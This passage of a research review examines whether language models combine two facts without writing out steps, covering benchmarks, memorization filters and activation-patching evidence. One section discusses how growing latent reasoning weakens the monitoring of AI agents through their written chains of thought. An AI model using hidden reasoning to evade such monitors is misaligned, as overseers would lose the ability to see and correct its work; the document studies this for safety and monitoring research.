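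Other results suggest that fine-tuning and pretraining store facts differently. *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (2025) compares two ways of fine-tuning on statements and questions. Models that learned the statements first and the questions afterward recalled 9.7% of facts when asked in a new form, whereas models that learned both together recalled 88.6%. Only the mixed training led models to use a shared internal representation for a fact's statement and question forms. Fine-tuning usually adds facts in a separate stage, so it may store them in a less usable way than pretraining does. Shi's editing experiments suggest the same, since ordinary fine-tuning seemed to teach the model to output the word "Latvia" without teaching it to reason about the country.

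These results are compatible if the variety and mixture of the text matter more than whether the model learns it in pretraining or fine-tuning. Allen-Zhu and Li's models could not use unvaried biographies even though they had learned them in pretraining.

Models fail to combine two facts they have only seen separately. This is the clearest conclusion to carry over from small models to pretrained ones, as it holds for abstract codes, invented biographies and the pretrained models that Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned. But their experiment is a weak test of grokking, because it had 450 two-hop examples for 900 practiced facts, or half an example per fact, and made one pass through the data. Wang and colleagues used 7.2 examples per fact and more than a thousand passes.

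The rule that an isolated fact can never be the second step has only partly carried over to other experiments. It fits the semi-synthetic test, where the new fact came first, but Feng and colleagues succeeded with a new fact as the second step after training only the late layers. Ye and colleagues offer their results only as "preliminary guidance" on large models.

It is also unclear how these data requirements carry over to models trained on general text. In "Part 4.2", two-hop reasoning over facts in the prompt barely emerged in models with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens of such text, which is consistent with models needing many examples. But two-hop examples in ordinary text are rarely labeled and hard to count. Karmim and colleagues leave open whether related facts that happen to appear near each other in long documents could work as such examples.

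## Tests of large models on real-world facts

Researchers can also test a model on facts it learned in pretraining, without teaching it anything new. This rules out artificial fine-tuning as the cause of a failure, and it works on the strongest commercial models, which outsiders can use but can't freely retrain. But nobody outside the company can be sure that the answer to a two-hop question didn't appear in the training text.

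### The compositionality gap

A model may fail a two-hop question about real facts because it never learned one of them. Ofir Press and colleagues (2023) therefore looked only at questions for which a model could answer both one-hop questions. The compositionality gap is the share of these on which the model still gets the two-hop answer wrong:

compositionality gap = (both one-hop answers right, two-hop answer wrong) / (both one-hop answers right)

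Suppose a test asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the birth years of 200 people. For 100 of them, the model knows both the birth year and that year's winner. When it has to answer immediately, it names the right winner for 40 of those 100 and gets the other 60 wrong, so its compositionality gap is 60%. If it also names the right winner for 6 of the remaining 100 people, its overall accuracy is 46/200, or 23%, but that figure doesn't separate missing knowledge from failed reasoning. For those six, the model lacked at least one of the facts, so it presumably guessed or used a shortcut, and it may have done the same for some of the 40.

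The gap can grow even when a model improves. Newer models know more obscure facts, so the calculation includes harder questions, as in this invented example.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Famous people for whom it knows both facts | 100 | 100 |
| Two-hop answers right | 40 | 50 |
| Obscure people for whom it knows both facts | 0 | 100 |
| Two-hop answers right | 0 | 10 |
| Compositionality gap | 60% | 70% |

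*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by comparing models only on questions for which all of them know both facts.

### Removing questions that allow shortcuts

Yang and colleagues' test, SOCRATES, has 7,232 questions based on Wikidata. They introduce the problem it guards against by asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The answer is the United States, which hosted the 1984 Games. But a model could also give that answer because Johansson is American, or because the United States is a common answer to questions about countries. Their rules would exclude this question because the answer is also Johansson's country of birth.

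The researchers also dropped questions in which the subject's name gives away the bridge entity. For example, the name "University of Washington" suggests the United States, so a model could name the national anthem of the university's country while knowing almost nothing about the university. The researchers had two language models guess the country from the name alone and removed the question if either was right. Natalie Portman, who was born in Israel, passed this check because neither model guessed Israel from her name.

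Next, the researchers searched about 4.8 billion documents from six public training datasets for text that could have taught a model the answer directly. They removed a question if its subject and answer, under any of their listed names, appeared in the same document. About 32,000 of 100,000 questions remained. They then reduced the number of questions with a year as the bridge, which far outnumbered the rest.

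Models differ in what they can guess, so the researchers checked for guessing during the test. Like Balesni and colleagues, they asked each question again in two shortened versions, one without the subject ("the year the person was born") and one without the first relation ("in the year"). If a model got the full question and either shortened version right, they discarded the question for that model. They also discarded replies that listed several candidate answers or named the bridge entity before the answer.

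Average scores were about three times as high on a dataset with almost the same mix of relations but none of these filters. Most of an older dataset, Compositional Celebrities by Press and colleagues, would have failed the document search. In 85% of its questions, the subject and the answer appear together in at least one document of Dolma, a public training dataset. For questions about the capital of a celebrity's country, the figure was 100%.

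However, a shared document does not prove that there is a shortcut. The figure was also 100% for questions about the rounded latitude of the celebrity's country, probably because a number like 60 appears in many documents about all sorts of people.

### What the filters miss

A search of public datasets can't find private training data. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some models might have been trained on synthetic text generated from databases like Wikidata, which could state many two-hop answers outright. They thought this very unlikely because the models scored so low without written steps, but that argument doesn't apply to newer models that score high. Searching by name also misses documents that identify Johansson only as the star of a film or give the answer in another language. The researchers also searched the web with Google, which can't find private training data either,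 and high scores on questions with a country as the bridge persisted.

The shortened questions don't catch shortcuts that rely on partial knowledge. Suppose the question is who won the Nobel Prize in the year Johansson was born, and the model's internal state captures only that she was born in the 1980s. Without her name, the model guesses among a century of laureates and fails, so the question stays in the test. With her name, it guesses among about ten and is right roughly 10% of the time. The one-hop check would not reveal the problem, because the model may know the exact year when asked directly.

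The guessing filter can also remove real successes. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and also gets 20 of those 40 right when the question is shortened. The filter drops those 20 questions, so the score falls from 40% to 25% (20 of 80). But the model may still have worked out some of the dropped answers, even if its default guess is "United States".

### Why the type of bridge matters

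Yang and colleagues tested 41 models. The table shows how often the best two answered correctly without writing out steps when they knew both facts.

| Questions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All | 8.4% | 7.6% |
| Bridge is a country | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Bridge is a year | 6.7% | 5.7% |

The overall scores mostly reflect the mix of questions, because the bridge is a year in 6,975 of the 7,232 (96%). If countries and years had counted equally, both models would have scored about 45%. The country result is also narrow, since it rests on at most 166 questions, and 101 of them ask for the national anthem of the country where a university is located. The year scores are so low that guesses based on a rough idea of the birth year could account for them.

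Missing knowledge can't explain the difference, since the scores include only questions for which the model knew both facts. GPT-4o also answered 92.8% of the questions correctly when it wrote out the steps. Yang and colleagues suspect that pretraining text combines facts about countries more often. People often write about the language or currency of the country where someone was born, but they rarely mention who won a Nobel Prize in that person's birth year. This explanation would fit the experiments on small models, which could usually use a fact as the second step only if their training had included examples of using it that way.

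Larger models did only slightly better at answering immediately. GPT-4o scored 6.7 points higher than GPT-4o mini on questions for which both knew the facts, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 2.4 points higher than Gemini 1.5 Flash. Size helped much more when the models wrote out their steps.

The study's best evidence against memorization comes from a much weaker model, OLMo 7B. Its developers published its training text in order, along with saved versions from throughout pretraining, so Yang and colleagues could confirm that the subject and the answer of a question never appeared in the same training sequence. For 110 questions, the model knew both facts needed to answer at some point and was probably not guessing. It answered 13 of them correctly at some point, and in 12 of those cases it learned the two facts first, as expected if it combined them. But the researchers checked 557 saved versions,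 so the model had many chances to be right once by luck.

### Questions linked by an arbitrary number

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, used a different method to make memorization unlikely. Each question requires the model to recall a fact that is a whole number, then use that number for something unrelated. One asks which element has an atomic number equal to the number of representatives Colorado has in the US House. Colorado has eight, so the answer is oxygen. A web page that mentions both Colorado and oxygen is unlikely to connect them in this way.

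A three-hop question asks for the state flower of the Nth state to join the Union, where N is Alexander Pushkin's age at death. Pushkin died at 37, the 37th state was Nebraska, and its flower is the goldenrod. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly without writing out any steps.

Greenblatt also chose the questions so that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. The questions avoid phrases that practically name the bridge entity, such as "17th US president" for Andrew Johnson. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single steps correctly, so missing knowledge explains few of its failures.

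| | Two-hop | Three-hop |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, best prompt | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, with counting | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with counting | 60% | 34% |

"With counting" means that the numbers from 1 to 300 followed the question. They contain no information about the answer, but the model can use the computation it does on each one to work on the problem. In a standard transformer, the extra text allows more parallel computation but adds no layers, so it can't lengthen the chain of steps. Repeating the question several times helped about as much. The model still writes nothing before its answer, so this counts as latent reasoning. A test without such aids would have missed almost half of Gemini 3 Pro's three-hop successes.

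Users can't switch off Gemini 3 Pro's hidden reasoning. Greenblatt worked around this by supplying the start of the model's reply and marking a response wrong if it came back with any reasoning. The model might still have reasoned without the service reporting it, and Greenblatt put the chance that this greatly inflated the scores at a little under 10%. All the models were at or near chance on four-hop questions, which would be surprising if Gemini 3 Pro had used hidden reasoning.

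The scores also depend on which facts are tested, so they are not a fixed measure of either model's ability to reason. On a subset with better-known facts, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, but Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%.

Models do much better when neither lookup depends on the other. In January 2023, the researcher Leo Gao predicted that language models would still struggle to combine facts without writing out the steps, and he proposed two test questions. The first is to add uranium's atomic number to Euler's age at death, which gives 92 + 76 = 168. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each answered correctly in all 128 attempts. The second is to name the element whose atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. The answer is lead. Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly 80% of the time with counting and 20% without, while Opus 4.5 never did.

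Gao's questions had been public for years, so the models could have seen the answers in training. Greenblatt therefore wrote new questions of the same kinds.

| New questions | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Add two facts | 85.7% | 89.0% |
| Add two facts, then name the element with that number | 7.3% | 36.0% |

The large drop comes from adding one dependent step, even though naming an element from its atomic number is easy on its own. Small models trained from scratch showed the same pattern. They could compare two people's ages much more easily than they could chain two facts.

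### Models released later in 2026

Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4 date from 2025, and newer models can do more without writing out their steps. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests for this because people often supervise AI agents by reading their written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make this supervision possible are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

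In one test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The hardest problems that earlier models could solve this way would take such a student about 6 minutes. Because the prompt for a mathematics problem supplies most of the information needed, this result does not measure how well GPT-6 Astra combines facts learned in training. But it makes it plausible that the newest models can perform longer chains of latent steps, so scores from 2025 may greatly understate what they can do.

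In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draganover (2026) connects this ability to better text prediction. The post collects evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more without a chain of thought. Perplexity is the exponential of a model's average loss per token, so it falls as the model gets better at predicting text. The post also cites reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, like some of the small models trained from scratch. Looping could make it easier for the model to chain facts.

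### Whether higher scores mean more reasoning

The argument that models infer the answers is that there are far too many combinations to memorize. If 300 questions each have a number as the answer and there are ten ways to use that number, they form 3,000 two-hop questions, and almost nobody has a reason to write down any of the answers. A model that knows the single facts and how to link them can answer all 3,000 without having to learn each answer separately.

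Larger models may score higher partly because they have learned more shortcuts. They train on more text, remember rarer associations and may have practiced on synthetic questions much like the test. Greenblatt asked readers not to publish one set of generated questions, since later models could then train on them. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, warns that misleading cues in real-world data make genuine reasoning hard to distinguish from reliable shortcuts. Rising scores therefore don't show how much of the gain comes from reasoning. The link with perplexity doesn't show this either, because a model may predict text better partly by having memorized more of it.

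This reply is strong for ordinary trivia, such as the capital of a celebrity's country, but weaker for Greenblatt's questions. A memorized answer takes only one lookup, so irrelevant numbers, such as a count, should hardly help, yet they nearly doubled Gemini 3 Pro's three-hop score. The scores also fall roughly as expected if the model links facts one at a time. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions correctly. These need one link, so it should answer 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of three-hop questions, which need two. It scored 34%. For Opus 4, the same calculation predicts 10%, and the score was 7%. The calculation fails for four-hop questions, where it predicts 22% for Gemini 3 Pro. The model may have too few layers to complete the third link.

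Some of the links may be easier than they look. An atomic number is almost a second name for an element, so going from technetium to 43 may take very little work. Developers may also have trained their models on generated questions of the same form. If the tested combinations were new, a model would still have to combine the facts, but it would have learned to do so from those questions rather than from ordinary text.

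## Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can't tell from the answer "Showing" alone whether a model went from Russ to Hay to Showing or used a direct link from Russ to Showing. They can better distinguish the two routes if they can inspect and change the model's internal state, because only the two-step route passes through Hay.

Two findings together would be good evidence that the model goes from Russ to Hay to Showing. First, the model's internal state should represent Hay once it has processed "Russ's spouse", although the question never names Hay. Second, changing that representation should change the answer to match. Suppose the model has also learned that someone called Ha was born in Active. If researchers replace the representation of Hay with that of Ha, the answer should change from "Showing" to "Active". If the model instead relies on a direct link from Russ to Showing,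 the swap should make no difference.

### Reading, replacing and tracing internal states

After each layer, a model has a list of numbers for every token, called the token's state at that layer. To predict the next token, the model multiplies the final state by a matrix to get a score for every possible token, then converts the scores to probabilities. The simplest way to read an earlier state is to do the same calculation on it, a method called the logit lens. If the state at the end of "Russ's spouse" gives "Hay" a high probability, that state probably represents Hay.

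Patchscopes is a more flexible method. Researchers give the model a second prompt containing a few short descriptions, such as "Samsung: Samsung is a South Korean multinational corporation", followed by a placeholder. They replace the placeholder's state with the one they want to read and let the model continue the text. If it writes "John Lennon" and describes a musician, the state represents John Lennon.

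Reading a state shows what information is there, but not whether the model uses it. For that, researchers use activation patching:

1. They run the model on one prompt and save the state of a chosen token at a chosen layer.
2. They run it on another prompt and replace one state with the saved one.
3. The remaining layers run as usual, and the researchers check whether the answer has changed.

Damaging a state can also show how much it contributes to an answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, add random noise to the subject of a question, save the resulting states and patch them one at a time into a normal run:

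effect = P(correct answer in the normal run) − P(correct answer with one damaged state)

Researchers can also block the attention between two tokens, which stops information from moving directly from one to the other. If the answer changes, the model probably needed that information.

### Early evidence for each step

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024), Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues looked for the two steps separately. They gave Llama 2 models 45,595 prompts about real facts, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. Some of these researchers later built the SOCRATES test.

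For the first step, they used the logit lens to measure how strongly the model's internal state at the end of the song title suggested "Stevie". They then replaced "Superstition" with another song, such as "Thriller", and measured again. At the best layer, the original title suggested the bridge more strongly in 71% of cases for the smallest model and 78% for the largest, compared with 50% by chance.

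For the second step, the researchers nudged the state in the direction that most increased the probability of "Stevie". If the model uses the bridge, the nudge should make its predictions more like those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". It did so in 64% of cases for the smallest model and 61% for the largest, so only the first step improved with size.

Both signs appeared together in up to 46% of prompts for the smallest model, compared with 25% by chance. But one sign appeared in 71% of prompts and the other in 64%, so they would appear together in about 45% even if they were unrelated. The test also counts any change in the right direction, however small.

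The evidence was stronger for some types of question than for others. In the best case, 12 of the 52 types showed both signs in more than 64% of prompts. One type that did well in every model was about the national anthem of a country identified by its president. This fits the later SOCRATES result that models do best when the bridge is a country.

### Bridges that appear too late

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) compared questions that models answered correctly with ones they got wrong despite knowing both facts. One example is "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. As in the SOCRATES test, the researchers removed questions that a model could answer from a shortened version. They then used Patchscopes to find where in the model the bridge and the answer first became readable. The table shows the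 results for Llama 3 8B.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge readable at the end of "Imagine" | 46% | 46% |
| Average layer where it first appears | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| Answer readable at the end of the question | 74% | 40% |
| Average layer where it first appears | 13.5 | 17.2 |

The bridge was just as readable when the model failed, so finding it inside a model is weak evidence that the model can use it. The timing did differ, and Biran and colleagues suggest that when the bridge appears late, the remaining layers may not store the fact needed for the second step. A late bridge can't explain every failure, because in two of the six models the bridge appeared slightly earlier on average when the answer was wrong.

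To test the explanation, they copied a state from a later layer back to an earlier one and ran the model from there. This "back-patching" lets the model use the early layers again. It corrected 32% to 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the token.

Those figures rest on a lenient criterion, since a question counted as corrected if back-patching worked for any pair of layers. A model with 32 layers has 496 such pairs, so some successes may be due to chance. Back-patching states from unrelated questions the same number of times would show how many successes to expect by chance.

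A bridge can also appear in a form that the next lookup can't use, as Balesni and colleagues suspected of Hay. Lin and colleagues tested this in a small model trained on single facts, before they added trivial statements such as "Hay is Hay" to the training data. They saved the state from which the model predicts the bridge and patched it in place of the bridge's name in a one-hop question. For facts that had not appeared in two-hop training examples, the model never gave the right answer, so the state that led it to output "Hay" did not work as a substitute for the word "Hay" in the input.

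The steps may not always happen in order. Liu and colleagues found that the bridge appeared before the answer in two-hop questions, but not always in longer ones. In four-hop questions, Llama 3 8B's final answer was readable at the last token by layer 4.2 on average, while the first bridge became readable at the subject only at layer 5.6. They propose that the model recalls many related facts early and selects among them later. With real facts, an early answer could also come from a direct association between the subject and the answer.

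### Two routes from Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a more convincing swap in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. The prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin".

The researchers used a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues. They trained a replacement for part of Claude. It is built from 30 million units called features, many of which respond to a recognizable concept, such as Texas. For a given prompt, the researchers could then draw a graph of which features strengthen or weaken others. Because the graph describes the replacement, they had to check its predictions in Claude itself.

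In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in Claude, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento". A stored link from Dallas to Austin could not produce that answer, so Claude must be able to use the state to find the capital.

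However, the graph also contained direct connections from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model used two-step reasoning and a shortcut at the same time, and they found several parallel routes in almost every prompt they studied. A model can therefore both reason its way to an answer and remember it on the same prompt.

The example doesn't show how common two-step reasoning is. The researchers chose cases where their method worked, and they estimate that it gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

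### Patching the bridge after fine-tuning

The Dallas facts came from pretraining. Shi instead studied a model that had learned through fine-tuning that the skater Yulia Lipnitskaya is a citizen of Latvia. The model couldn't name her country's official language, and Shi used patching to find out why.

Shi first gave the original model the sentence "This is about Latvia" and saved its state at a middle layer at the end of "Latvia". In the fine-tuned model, Shi then replaced only the state at the same layer at the end of the phrase describing her country, using the saved state. The table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5 7B on 213 questions phrased as sentences to complete. The ranges cover ordinary fine-tuning and the other training methods that Shi compared with LEGIBLE.

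| State at the bridge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The fine-tuned model's own | 21–28% |
| The new entity, such as Latvia | 54–55% |
| The old entity or an unrelated one | At most 20% |

With the new entity in place, accuracy also reached 35% to 45% in Llama 3 8B and 45% to 51% in Qwen3 8B.

The comparison with wrong entities is essential because patching could improve the answer even if it supplied the wrong country. Patching removes whatever the fine-tuned model had at the bridge, which might be interfering with the answer. It also supplies a clear representation of some country, which might prompt the model to name a language and sometimes guess correctly. If either effect explained the improvement, patching in an unrelated country would have helped too. It did not, so the gain must depend on information about Latvia in particular.

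A stricter test would also check what the model answers after a wrong patch. Patching in Estonia at the bridge should make the model answer "Estonian", just as patching in California made it answer "Sacramento". Low accuracy alone shows only that the wrong entity did not lead to the right answer, and the model may have answered with nonsense.

Shi also ran the experiment in reverse. LEGIBLE trains the bridge phrase to resemble the new entity. Models trained this way at the patched layer answered 51% to 53% of the questions correctly, but putting the old entity back lowered this to between 12% and 31%. Changing the bridge therefore affected accuracy in both directions.

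Timing also mattered in separate tests on the original Qwen2.5 model, where supplying the bridge helped at layers 2 to 10 but not at late layers. When Shi blocked attention from later tokens to the bridge, starting at layer 24 of 28, the model kept 99% of its correct answers, so it had nearly finished using the bridge by then.

Before fine-tuning, the state at layer 24 was closer to the new entity than to the old one in 23% of questions. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to only 38%, even though the models could state the new facts almost perfectly. This supports Shi's view that the second lookup still works but often starts from the wrong entity.

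The patch doesn't show that a model can find the bridge by itself, because the researcher supplies it. The saved state may also contain more than the country's identity. By the middle layers, the model may already have added "Latvian" to its representation of Latvia, and the later layers would then only have to select it. The wrong-entity comparison can't rule this out, because a state for Estonia would not contain "Latvian".

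### When patching misleads

Patching can make a model use a route that it never uses normally. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how this can happen when researchers replace only part of a state. One part of the state may vary between prompts without affecting the output, while another could affect the output but normally stays constant. A patch that mixes the two can carry the variation from the first part into the second and change the answer. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a case from that work in which patching one direction in a component reduced a model's preference for the right answer by 46.7%, while patching the whole component slightly increased it.

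*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses simple geometry to show why patches often create unnatural states. Suppose the natural states fill a circle of radius r, including the points (r, 0) and (0, r). A patch that combines the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the circle, about 1.41r from its center. This unnatural state is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it can also activate a hidden pathway.

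To measure how often patching succeeds through pathways a model doesn't normally use, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted pathways in four language models. These pathways were inactive on every normal test prompt. Liu and Chen then used a method that searches for the most effective patch. When the planted pathways pushed individual units outside their normal range, 81% to 100% of the method's successes on a task about choosing "he" or "she" depended mainly on those pathways.

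Such cases made up at most 0.8% of successes in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models. In unmodified Qwen2.5 7B, about 30% of successes on a grammar task were suspicious, but only when the researchers kept the search away from the signal the model normally uses. Their check can also miss pathways in which every unit stays within its normal range.

Shi's experiment is less exposed to this problem because it copies a whole state from an ordinary sentence instead of searching for one that works. But the copied state can still be unnatural in its new position. Shi also put the new entity at the bridge in the original Qwen2.5 model, which had not learned the new facts. The patched model gave the answer that fits the new entity in 68% of questions, whereas the unpatched model combined its own facts correctly only 51% of the time. The patch therefore shows that the later layers can do more with a clear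 bridge than the model usually achieves.

Failing to read a bridge is also weak evidence that the model didn't use one. Shi applied the logit lens to 1,302 facts that Qwen2.5 7B knew about who wrote a work. The author was among the ten most likely tokens in 78% of cases where the model was about to state the name, but in at most 0.1% where a phrase only described the author. Yet the model could combine about half of its original facts in the main test. It may represent the bridge in a form that the logit lens can't read, or it may reach some answers without a bridge.

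Even a successful swap doesn't measure how much each route contributed to the original answer. Claude's answer of "Sacramento" after the swap shows that the route through the state can determine the answer, but the direct link also supported "Austin". Using invented facts in separate documents reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Lin and colleagues found that correct two-hop answers from fine-tuned language models consistently coincided with a direct association between subject and answer, even though the training data contained no two-hop questions.
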